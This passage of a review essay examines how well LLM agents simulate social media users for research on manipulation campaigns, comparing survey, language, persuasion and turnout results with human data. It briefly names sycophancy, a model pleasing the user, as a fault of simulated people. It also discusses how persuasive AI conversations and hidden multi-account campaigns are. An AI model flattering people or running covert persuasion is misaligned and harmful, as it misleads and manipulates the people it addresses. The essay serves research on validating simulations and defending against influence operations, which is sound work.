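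Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues warned against the method in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). Anthis, Liu and colleagues cite them in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) for finding that simulated political opinions varied too little and that small changes to a prompt could greatly change the answers.

A group of agents can have the right average opinion and still vary too little. For example, if ten people and the ten agents that represent them rate their support for candidate A from 0 to 10, the two averages could match even though the agents' ratings are closer together.

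| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Ratings from 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Agents | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.2 | 8 |

If a campaign can influence only those with ratings from 3 to 7, it can influence four of the people but eight of the agents. The simulation therefore doubles the campaign's potential audience, and a researcher who compared only the average ratings would miss this error.

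The agents' standard deviation in this example is 70 percent of the people's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues found the same figure for agents based on demographics. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart.

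In the 2024 version of the study, agents given the interview transcripts were 85 percent as accurate at predicting participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure is not the share of answers the agents got right. Park and colleagues have since revised their study and now use Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of late 2026.

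| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Agents based on demographic data were hardly more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Many simulated networks use personas of this kind, so their simulated users may be poor guides to how particular people would respond. Basing agents on interviews improves accuracy, and the interviews need not last two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent.

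Richer information also reduced several errors at the level of the group, but did not remove them.

| | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

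The correlations show that an agent's ideology predicts its views on other subjects better than a person's does. The last row comes from five published experiments on subjects such as how perceived intent affects blame. The agents mostly ranked the five effects correctly but greatly exaggerated their size. Five experiments are too few to show how much agents would exaggerate the effect of a political campaign.

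More detailed information about participants did not help the prompted agents predict choices in economic games, where people could earn real money by cooperating or by keeping money for themselves. None of the agents predicted a participant's choices better than the group average did. People's descriptions of themselves may therefore be a poor guide to how they act when something is at stake.

Current models can also predict fairly well how a group's answers differ from those of its country. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result of a survey question and asked how a group, such as an age band, had answered. On questions new to Imam's model, Opus 5.5 placed about 3.3 percent of the answers in the wrong category, Opus 5 about 3.7 percent and Imam's model 4.7 percent. Imam founded the company that develops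 that model and does not disclose the model's training data, but this comparison favours the competitors.

Having the national result makes the task much easier, but a researcher who simulates the response to an invented rumour has no such result to start from. Imam's model also predicted how passengers would respond to a planned metro closure. When it started from a standard transport estimate, 11.8 percent of the simulated passengers changed their behaviour. Without that estimate, 45 percent did, and the length of the delay made almost no difference. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody can check either figure.

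### Language

People often fail to recognise machine-written posts, as participants did in Radivojevic and colleagues' experiment, so human judges are a weak test of realism. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a trained classifier instead. They had nine open models write replies as particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. The classifier had to tell these replies from real ones, and guessing would have been right half the time.

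The classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time when the models had only a description of the user, and still about 70 to 80 percent with the best settings. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote no more convincingly than much smaller ones. The test included no large commercial models, which may write differently.

Descriptions of users did little to make the models' replies harder to detect. Adding ten of the user's real replies as examples lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Emotional tone and toxicity (rude or hostile language) still distinguished the models' replies from real ones. In a simulated network, these differences matter more than detection, because other agents respond to the tone of the posts they read.

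Simulated replies that sounded more human were less similar in meaning to what the real person had said. Median similarity (where 1 means identical in meaning) fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. The decline matters more than the low scores, because two people would seldom write the same reply either.

Pagan and colleagues then had the models write 20 replies to each post. The reply closest in meaning to the real one was also the most likely to pass as human in only 5 to 10 percent of cases, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Researchers may therefore have to choose between making simulated users sound human and making their replies match what real users say.

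Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, made replies harder to detect mainly for models already trained to follow instructions. It made replies from some of the other models easier to detect.

Münker and colleagues fine-tuned a small instruction-following model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on political posts and replies from X. They measured how many words and phrases a generated reply shared with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German ones. They suspect the base model was originally trained on much more English text. They had also collected nearly a hundred times as many English replies as German ones.

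Another of their models predicted whether a user would reply to a given post. It was right 98 percent of the time in English and about 70 percent in German. However, the user had replied to half of the test posts, whereas users normally ignore most of what they see, so an agent based on this model could still reply far too often.

Münker and colleagues recommend validating agents in the same setting as the simulation. Their training data left out reposts and posts with links, and covered only the most active users. Agents that pass their English test could therefore still be unrealistic in a study of how ordinary people share a campaign's links.

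Giving models real example posts can also make them caricature political users. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Jacopo Nudo and colleagues had six models reply to political posts as 1,186 real X users during the 2024 American election. The models received either a score for each user's political leaning or the user's biography and 30 past tweets.

About 45 percent of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users took the Republican side with the score alone, compared with 95 percent with the tweets. But among users the researchers had classified as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent. All the example tweets were about politics, so a user's full posting history might produce a less partisan agent.

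The agents also exaggerated the outward signs of partisanship. About 13 percent of the real tweets contained emojis and 4 percent contained hashtags, while Mistral agents used them in more than 49 percent of replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often in Democratic tweets as people did. About 5 percent of people's replies were toxic. Agents given only a user's political leaning were rarely toxic, but Google's models exceeded the human rate when given the user's tweets. Nudo and colleagues found the exaggeration on both sides, but more consistently for right-leaning users.

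Adding real tweets to make a bland simulated population more lifelike may remove the undecided users whom an election campaign most wants to reach.

### Behaviour

In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated three Reddit discussions, each with about 1,400 to 2,000 users, and compared the agents with the real participants. The agents' average F1 for matching the real person was 0.63 on the side taken, 0.61 on the emotion expressed and 0.72 on the type of comment, such as an opinion or a call for action. As a group, the agents leaned slightly more to one side than the real users and disagreed less among themselves.

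The researchers then gave the agents a memory for social knowledge and past interactions, and told them to interpret the situation, set a goal and weigh possible responses before acting. F1 for matching real users rose to 0.75 on which side they took and 0.70 on emotion. The error in the group's average opinion fell by about half, from 0.108 to 0.052, but the agents' opinions still varied too little, and the error in their spread hardly changed, from 0.087 to 0.082.

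Zhang and colleagues also gave 200 people and 200 agents stories about social conflicts, such as learning that a close friend had held a party without inviting them, and asked how angry or rejected they would feel and what they would do. On many questions, people used the whole five-point scale while the agents gave few extreme answers. The agents' answers to different questions were also too closely correlated, as in Park and colleagues' survey. For example, the correlation between agents' willingness to threaten the other person and their willingness to hurt them was 0.86.

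Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents made on Chirper between April 2023 and May 2024. The agents showed homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others, and were about 1.9 times as likely to follow an account with similar posts.

The similarity between connected accounts also grew about sixfold in a year, even among agents that had started without a character description. Meanwhile, agents' posts moved away from their original descriptions. Social influence could explain the growing similarity, but so could a change in the model behind the accounts, and Hashemi and Macy do not claim to have established the cause. In a long simulation, the persona written at the start may no longer describe the user who encounters the campaign.

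Hashemi and Macy compared politics and toxicity in the network with findings from earlier studies of people. Assortativity is 0 when links are unrelated to a trait and 1 when they connect only accounts that share it.

| | People | Chirper agents |
|---|---|---|
| Links between liberals and conservatives, relative to chance | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Assortativity by politics | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Assortativity by toxicity, at least one toxic post | 0.125–0.150 | 0.064 |
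| Assortativity by toxicity, at least four toxic posts | 0.200–0.228 | 0.100 |

Two measures of political segregation point to opposite conclusions. The agents had fewer links across the political divide than people did, but their assortativity, or tendency to link to their own side, was also much lower. Both results could be correct, because assortativity accounts for how many links each side has. The comparison included 1,678 liberal agents and only 310 conservative ones, and the conservatives may have had few links of any kind. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether agents segregate more than people do.

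About 31 percent of the agents had posted something toxic, but these agents were less likely to be connected to one another than people who post toxic content are. The simulation would therefore have fewer close communities of hostile users for a campaign to rely on.

### Whether the faults can be fixed

Anthis and colleagues accept that simulated people have serious faults but argue that researchers can correct them. They identify five challenges:

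- low diversity, when simulated people are too alike;
- bias, when a model is systematically wrong about particular groups;
- sycophancy, when a model gives answers that please the user;
- alienness, when a model produces realistic results by processes unlike human thought;
- poor generalisation, when a model fails in situations unlike those it has learned from.

One example of low diversity comes from a game in which each player asks for 11 to 20 points and wins a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always choose 19 or 20, while people's choices vary widely around a median of 17. Sycophancy may explain why GPT-4 acts more trusting of other players than people do, and becomes more trusting when told to. Such excess trust would be a serious fault in a study of deception.

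Their proposed remedies include prompts based on interviews, models with less instruction training, and asking a model to predict a person's answer as an expert would instead of playing the person. They also cite a test across 70 American experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' inflated effects, because a model can predict which treatments work best and still exaggerate their effects.

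Later evidence supports part of the defence. Giving a model both a participant's interview and their survey answers roughly halved seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured. Fine-tuning an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions reduced most of the distortions further. Pagan and colleagues also found that models without instruction training wrote more like people than models with it.

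Greater general capability may not be enough to make simulated users match real ones. With demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o reproduced the spread of people's answers better than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Generalising from surveys is especially difficult in manipulation research, because a new campaign may make claims that no survey has asked about. Researchers have also tested most of these remedies on isolated answers, whereas agents in a network read each other's mistakes.

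Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for now mainly for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. A researcher could use them to choose which campaign tactics to test with people.

### How the faults could bias a manipulation study

No study has measured how much each fault changes the result of a simulated campaign, but the likely directions follow from the human comparisons.

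| Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Too few strong opinions | Too many users seem open to persuasion, and fringe messages find too few natural supporters |
| Attitudes tied too closely to ideology | Messages that appeal across party lines look too weak |
| Neutral users who become partisan | A campaign has too few undecided users to win over and too many sympathisers to spread its message |
| Exaggerated responses to treatments | Campaigns look too powerful |
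| Too little anger and hostility | Harassment looks too weak, and operators meet too little resistance |
| Writing that is too uniform | Ordinary users look coordinated, so coordination detectors perform too badly |

Simulated users' exaggerated responses and lack of strong opinions are probably their most serious faults for estimating a campaign's power, because both make persuasion look easier. A matched baseline does not solve this problem, since its users have the same faults. Partisan exaggeration matters more for studies of who spreads a message.

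Some of these errors can offset one another. A simulated population built from short demographic personas may have too many moderates, while one built from real political tweets may have too few. Researchers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that every simulation overstates a campaign's effect. Before adding any operators, they would need to compare the simulated users' spread of opinions, links between attitudes and share of neutral posts with data from the people they want to represent.

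## Whether simulated users are persuaded as real people are

A simulated population could match real people's opinions, language and activity and still respond differently to a campaign. A manipulation study needs simulated users to change their minds by the same amount as real people, for the same reasons and after the same number of exposures. Suppose real voters ignore a rumour until they have heard it from three different people, while simulated users believe it the first time. If everyone hears the rumour from ten people, both populations will believe it. But a small campaign that reaches each person once would succeed in the simulation and fail with real voters.

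To find such errors, researchers need measurements of how people respond to persuasion.

### How far AI conversations move people

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each person then talked with a randomly assigned chatbot that argued for one of the two. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on opponents. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, on what Scientific American describes as a 0-to-100 rating of candidate preference.

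The team found similar effects before elections in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), which covers this work and a companion study, says chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases.

The companion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some participants only read a 200-word message. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than a message it had written, which implies effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message.

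Kobi Hackenburg also led the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and champion debaters. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. The table shows how the effects on political attitudes faded.

| Form of persuasion | Effect straight afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
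| GPT-4o conversation, 2025 study | About 10 points | 36–42% of it remained after one month |
| AI conversation, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human conversation, 2026 study | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, not distinguishable from zero |

If simulated users are persuaded as real people are, the same conversations should move their average opinion by about 10 to 13 points, and most of that change should fade within a year. IO Factory's assumed update rule has no term for forgetting, so it could not reproduce the fading.

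The 2026 experiments also suggest that the number of factual claims AI made helps explain why people changed their minds. AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters with extra coaching. Across the conditions in two of the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

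In the human experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). But the GPT-3.5 agents that Chuang and colleagues studied drifted towards the factual answer even without interacting. Simulated users like these might reject false claims that would persuade real people, so a simulation could underestimate how persuasive disinformation is. The comparison is loose, because Chuang and colleagues used well-known falsehoods, while the inaccurate claims in the human experiments were points within longer policy arguments.

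### From a conversation to a hidden campaign

All these experiments tested persuasion on people who had agreed to take part. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Participants in the 2026 study were paid and spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation. The researchers acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A post in a feed competes with everything around it, and many users scroll past.

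A hidden campaign also has advantages over a chatbot in an experiment, because it can repeat its message through many accounts and conceal its motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades people less when they perceive it as politically biased. An operator posing as a retired nurse may avoid that suspicion. The conversation experiments therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on what a campaign could achieve.

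A written message resembles a post more closely than a conversation does, but the evidence on how much less persuasive it is than a conversation is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found attitude changes of 2.5 to 4 points and no evidence that conversation or tailoring worked better than one generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study may have been better able to detect a difference. If conversation adds 41 percent to a 3-point effect, the gain is only 1.2 points, which a smaller experiment can easily miss.

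The two studies agree more closely on the effect of tailoring messages to individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade added only 0.43 points on average. If simulated operators gain far more than this by adapting messages to each user's persona, researchers should suspect that the simulated users respond more strongly to messages matching their persona descriptions than real people do to messages tailored to them.

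### Facebook's turnout experiment

Two experiments on Facebook more closely resemble a manipulation campaign, because they measured what people did after seeing a message on a real platform. However, the messages openly urged people to vote, and no one hid who was behind them.

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. The message included an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the friends' pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

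The message that showed users' friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the purely informational one had no measurable effect. For each close friend who received the message with friends, a user was also 0.224 points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues estimate that this message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

Facebook friends who weren't close had no detectable effect on whether users voted, but made them slightly more likely to click "I Voted". People may copy a public gesture from a distant contact without changing what they do in private. A simulator that reproduces how a hashtag or slogan spreads could still be wrong about whether people vote.

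Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. The full treatment raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.44). They also tested the banner at the top of the page separately from stories in the feed about friends who had voted. Assigning a close friend to see the banner made a person about 0.10 points more likely to vote, but assigning a close friend to see the feed stories had no detectable effect on that person. The banner also had a button and a link to polling places, so its position may not explain the difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every item in a feed as an equally strong exposure.

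### The same experiment with simulated voters

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, by Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford University, recreates the 2010 experiment with 20,000 agents. Shirani and Bayati took demographic profiles from census data and matched them at random to accounts in a real Twitter network. The agents then adjusted whom they followed and named up to seven close friends. Each agent ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini or GPT-4.1 Nano, with the more capable models assigned to agents with more education and more demanding jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 generated each agent's political stance and voting habit, such as "rarely votes".

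In each session, an agent saw up to five posts and rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. The informational message told agents to vote or be silenced. The social message added the number of users who planned to vote and the ID numbers of up to six accounts the agent followed that were among them. The researchers ran five conditions:

- nobody received a message;
- everybody received the informational message;
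- everybody received the social message;
- the informational message reached 20, then 40, then 80 percent of agents;
- the social message reached agents in the same three stages.

The last two conditions imitate an experiment in which treated and untreated users share a network. Shirani and Bayati estimated the direct effect by comparing these two groups. They estimated the effect through contacts by subtracting the direct effect from the difference between a fully treated population and an untreated one. They repeated everything five times, which took more than three million model calls.

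The table gives effects on turnout in percentage points. The Facebook figures for the effect through friends follow from the published estimates.

| | Facebook, 2010 | Facebook, 2012 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message | 0.39 | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| Effect through friends or contacts | About 1.8 | About 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Effect of the informational message | 0.00 | Not tested | 1.2 |

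The social message was more effective than the informational one in the simulation, as it was on Facebook. But the simulation's direct effect was ten times as large as in 2010, and its informational message worked when Facebook's did not. The table shows that the simulated effect through contacts was close to the 2010 estimate. Shirani and Bayati describe the spread between agents as comparatively weak because it produced 0.4 votes for every direct one, compared with 4.7 on Facebook, but this ratio was low because the direct effect was so large. The match with the 2010 estimate could be a coincidence, because the estimates come from different methods and the 2012 figure is much lower.

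On Facebook, most of the additional votes came through close friends, but in the simulation most came from the message itself. A researcher who relied on a simulation with this error would overrate sending messages to strangers and underrate winning over people whom others trust.

### Why the simulated effect was so large

Shirani and Bayati point out that agents could see the message over 30 days, while Facebook users saw it only on election day, when some had already voted. Longer exposure explains part of the gap but probably not all of it, because in the early rounds the social message had already raised voting intentions by about 1.5 points, nearly four times the direct effect on turnout in 2010.

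They also note that other attempts to contact voters have raised turnout by 1 to 10 points, a range that includes their result. But those attempts used many kinds of contact, including conversations in person. Bond and colleagues cite an analysis of email experiments that suggests online appeals to vote don't work.

Another likely cause is that Shirani and Bayati placed the message directly above the question about voting, so an agent read it and immediately reported its intention to vote. A Facebook user could ignore the banner, and nobody asked for a rating afterwards. However, the survey also reminded agents of their previous rating, which may have reduced change by leading them to repeat it.

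The final vote depended heavily on these ratings. On election day, the prompt included the agent's latest likelihood of voting, with an instruction to consider it when answering whether it had voted. Shirani and Bayati conclude that stated intentions are a reliable proxy for voting, but the prompt had already linked the two. People often fail to do what they intended, but this design gives agents little reason to behave that way. A stricter version would show the message once, within the feed, and ask about voting later without mentioning the earlier rating.

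### Predicting an experiment the model may have read about

The simulation got the order of the messages right, but this is the result that a language model could most easily have learned in training. The paper by Bond and colleagues has 1,908 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and it appeared more than a decade before GPT-4.1. An agent could have learned that friends' names make an appeal more effective without remembering the figure of 0.39. Shirani and Bayati report no check for this. The large error in the size of the effects suggests that the agents did not simply repeat the published effects, but they could still have learned the order.

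Researchers can test whether the model is recalling a published result by asking for that result without any personas or network, as they do for simulated elections. They can also change the simulation in a way the published result does not cover, such as by naming accounts the agent dislikes. The best protection is to predict an experiment whose results did not exist when the model was trained. GPT-4's predictions of the 70 American experiments that Anthis and colleagues cite need the same checks.

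Another problem is that simulated effects can be far too large, as Park and colleagues also found. Dividing them all by a fixed number would correct this only if every effect were inflated by the same factor, which was not the case in the turnout simulation. Dividing by ten would bring the direct effect down to the 2010 figure, but it would also reduce the effect through contacts from 1.7 to 0.17 points, about a tenth of the real estimate.

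A more direct test would give people and agents the same messages and measure their opinions on the same scale, then again after the same delay. The September 2026 follow-up could be used for this, because the training data of a model trained before then cannot include how far those participants' opinions had returned towards their starting points.

Outside researchers can't show simulated users all the arguments that persuaded real ones, because the follow-up's public data includes only its measurements and 24 example conversations. The other transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, does not allow their release.

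### What each kind of test supports

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate simulations built with language models in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They found that the field had not addressed validation adequately and called this a key weakness. They also argued that language models may worsen the older difficulties of agent-based modelling, because the models are hard to interpret and simulations that use them are hard to standardise and repeat. Ye and colleagues cite the version published in Artificial Intelligence Review in 2026, which describes validation as "the central challenge" in its title.

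The word "validated" can refer to tests of very different strength. The table arranges four of them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the simulation must do | What a researcher may then say about a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Produce behaviour that people find believable | A campaign might unfold in this way |
| Known patterns | Reproduce regularities already seen on real platforms | These assumptions could explain how a campaign spreads |
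| Held-out data | Match human data not used to build or adjust it | The simulation gives a realistic background for a campaign, in the respects tested |
| Effect of an intervention | Predict how much a message or rule changes what people think or do | A similar campaign would probably move similar people by about this much |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 2023 plausibility test in which researchers interviewed agents, and human judges ranked the agents by how believable they were. The researchers also removed parts of the agents' software to see which parts made them convincing. Such tests can improve an agent's design, but the judges would not know whether a real person would have accepted or rejected a rumour, because a well-written reply may look just as believable either way.

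Matching a known pattern is harder, but several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Larooij and Törnberg's own simulated platform divided by party, as real networks do, and Michailidis and colleagues later traced most of that division to the personas. Changing the feed could work well if the feed causes the division, but may do little if the personas cause it. Researchers cannot tell which prediction is right from a match with the final pattern.

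Testing a simulation on held-out data makes it harder for designers to adjust it until it fits. TeleTwin passed part of such a test by tracking the daily rise and fall in attention to a war that its prompts had not mentioned. But people's ordinary reactions to news do not show how they would respond to a planted story, so a simulator could reproduce a month of posts and still mispredict the effect of adding one.

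Only a test against a real intervention directly measures whether simulated users change as real people do. The turnout simulation attempted such a test, but its designers already knew the result, which may also have been in the model's training data. The simulation put the messages in the right order, but this is closer to matching a known pattern than to predicting one. Its tenfold error makes it unsuitable for estimating votes.

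Researchers can strengthen any of these tests by rewording the prompts and checking whether the results change. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* mentions such checks of prompt sensitivity, which can reveal that a finding depends on the prompt's wording. But a stable result can still be wrong, because every version of the prompt may produce the same exaggerated response.

A successful prediction is also evidence of a simulator's accuracy only under conditions like those tested. A simulator that correctly predicts the effect of one 14-minute conversation may fail to predict the effect of a month of short posts from 50 accounts. To test that case, researchers need experiments in which consenting people encounter a coordinated group in a feed.

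*Using impression data to improve models of online social influence* describes an experiment with people that could be extended to test whether agents are persuaded in the same way. For five days, 287 paid volunteers used a mock platform. Of these, 160 ran one account each, 40 ran between four and eight accounts each, and 87 were observers. Participants knew they had joined a social media simulation but not that some people controlled several accounts. Researchers could show agents the posts the observers saw, in the same order, and compare how the two groups' opinions changed.

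Such a test would need more observers. If changes in opinion on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change among 87 people would have a margin of error of about 4.2 points, larger than the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters. The volunteers with several accounts also ran at least half of all the accounts assigned to post, so researchers could learn little from the experiment about a campaign that runs a small share of a platform's accounts.
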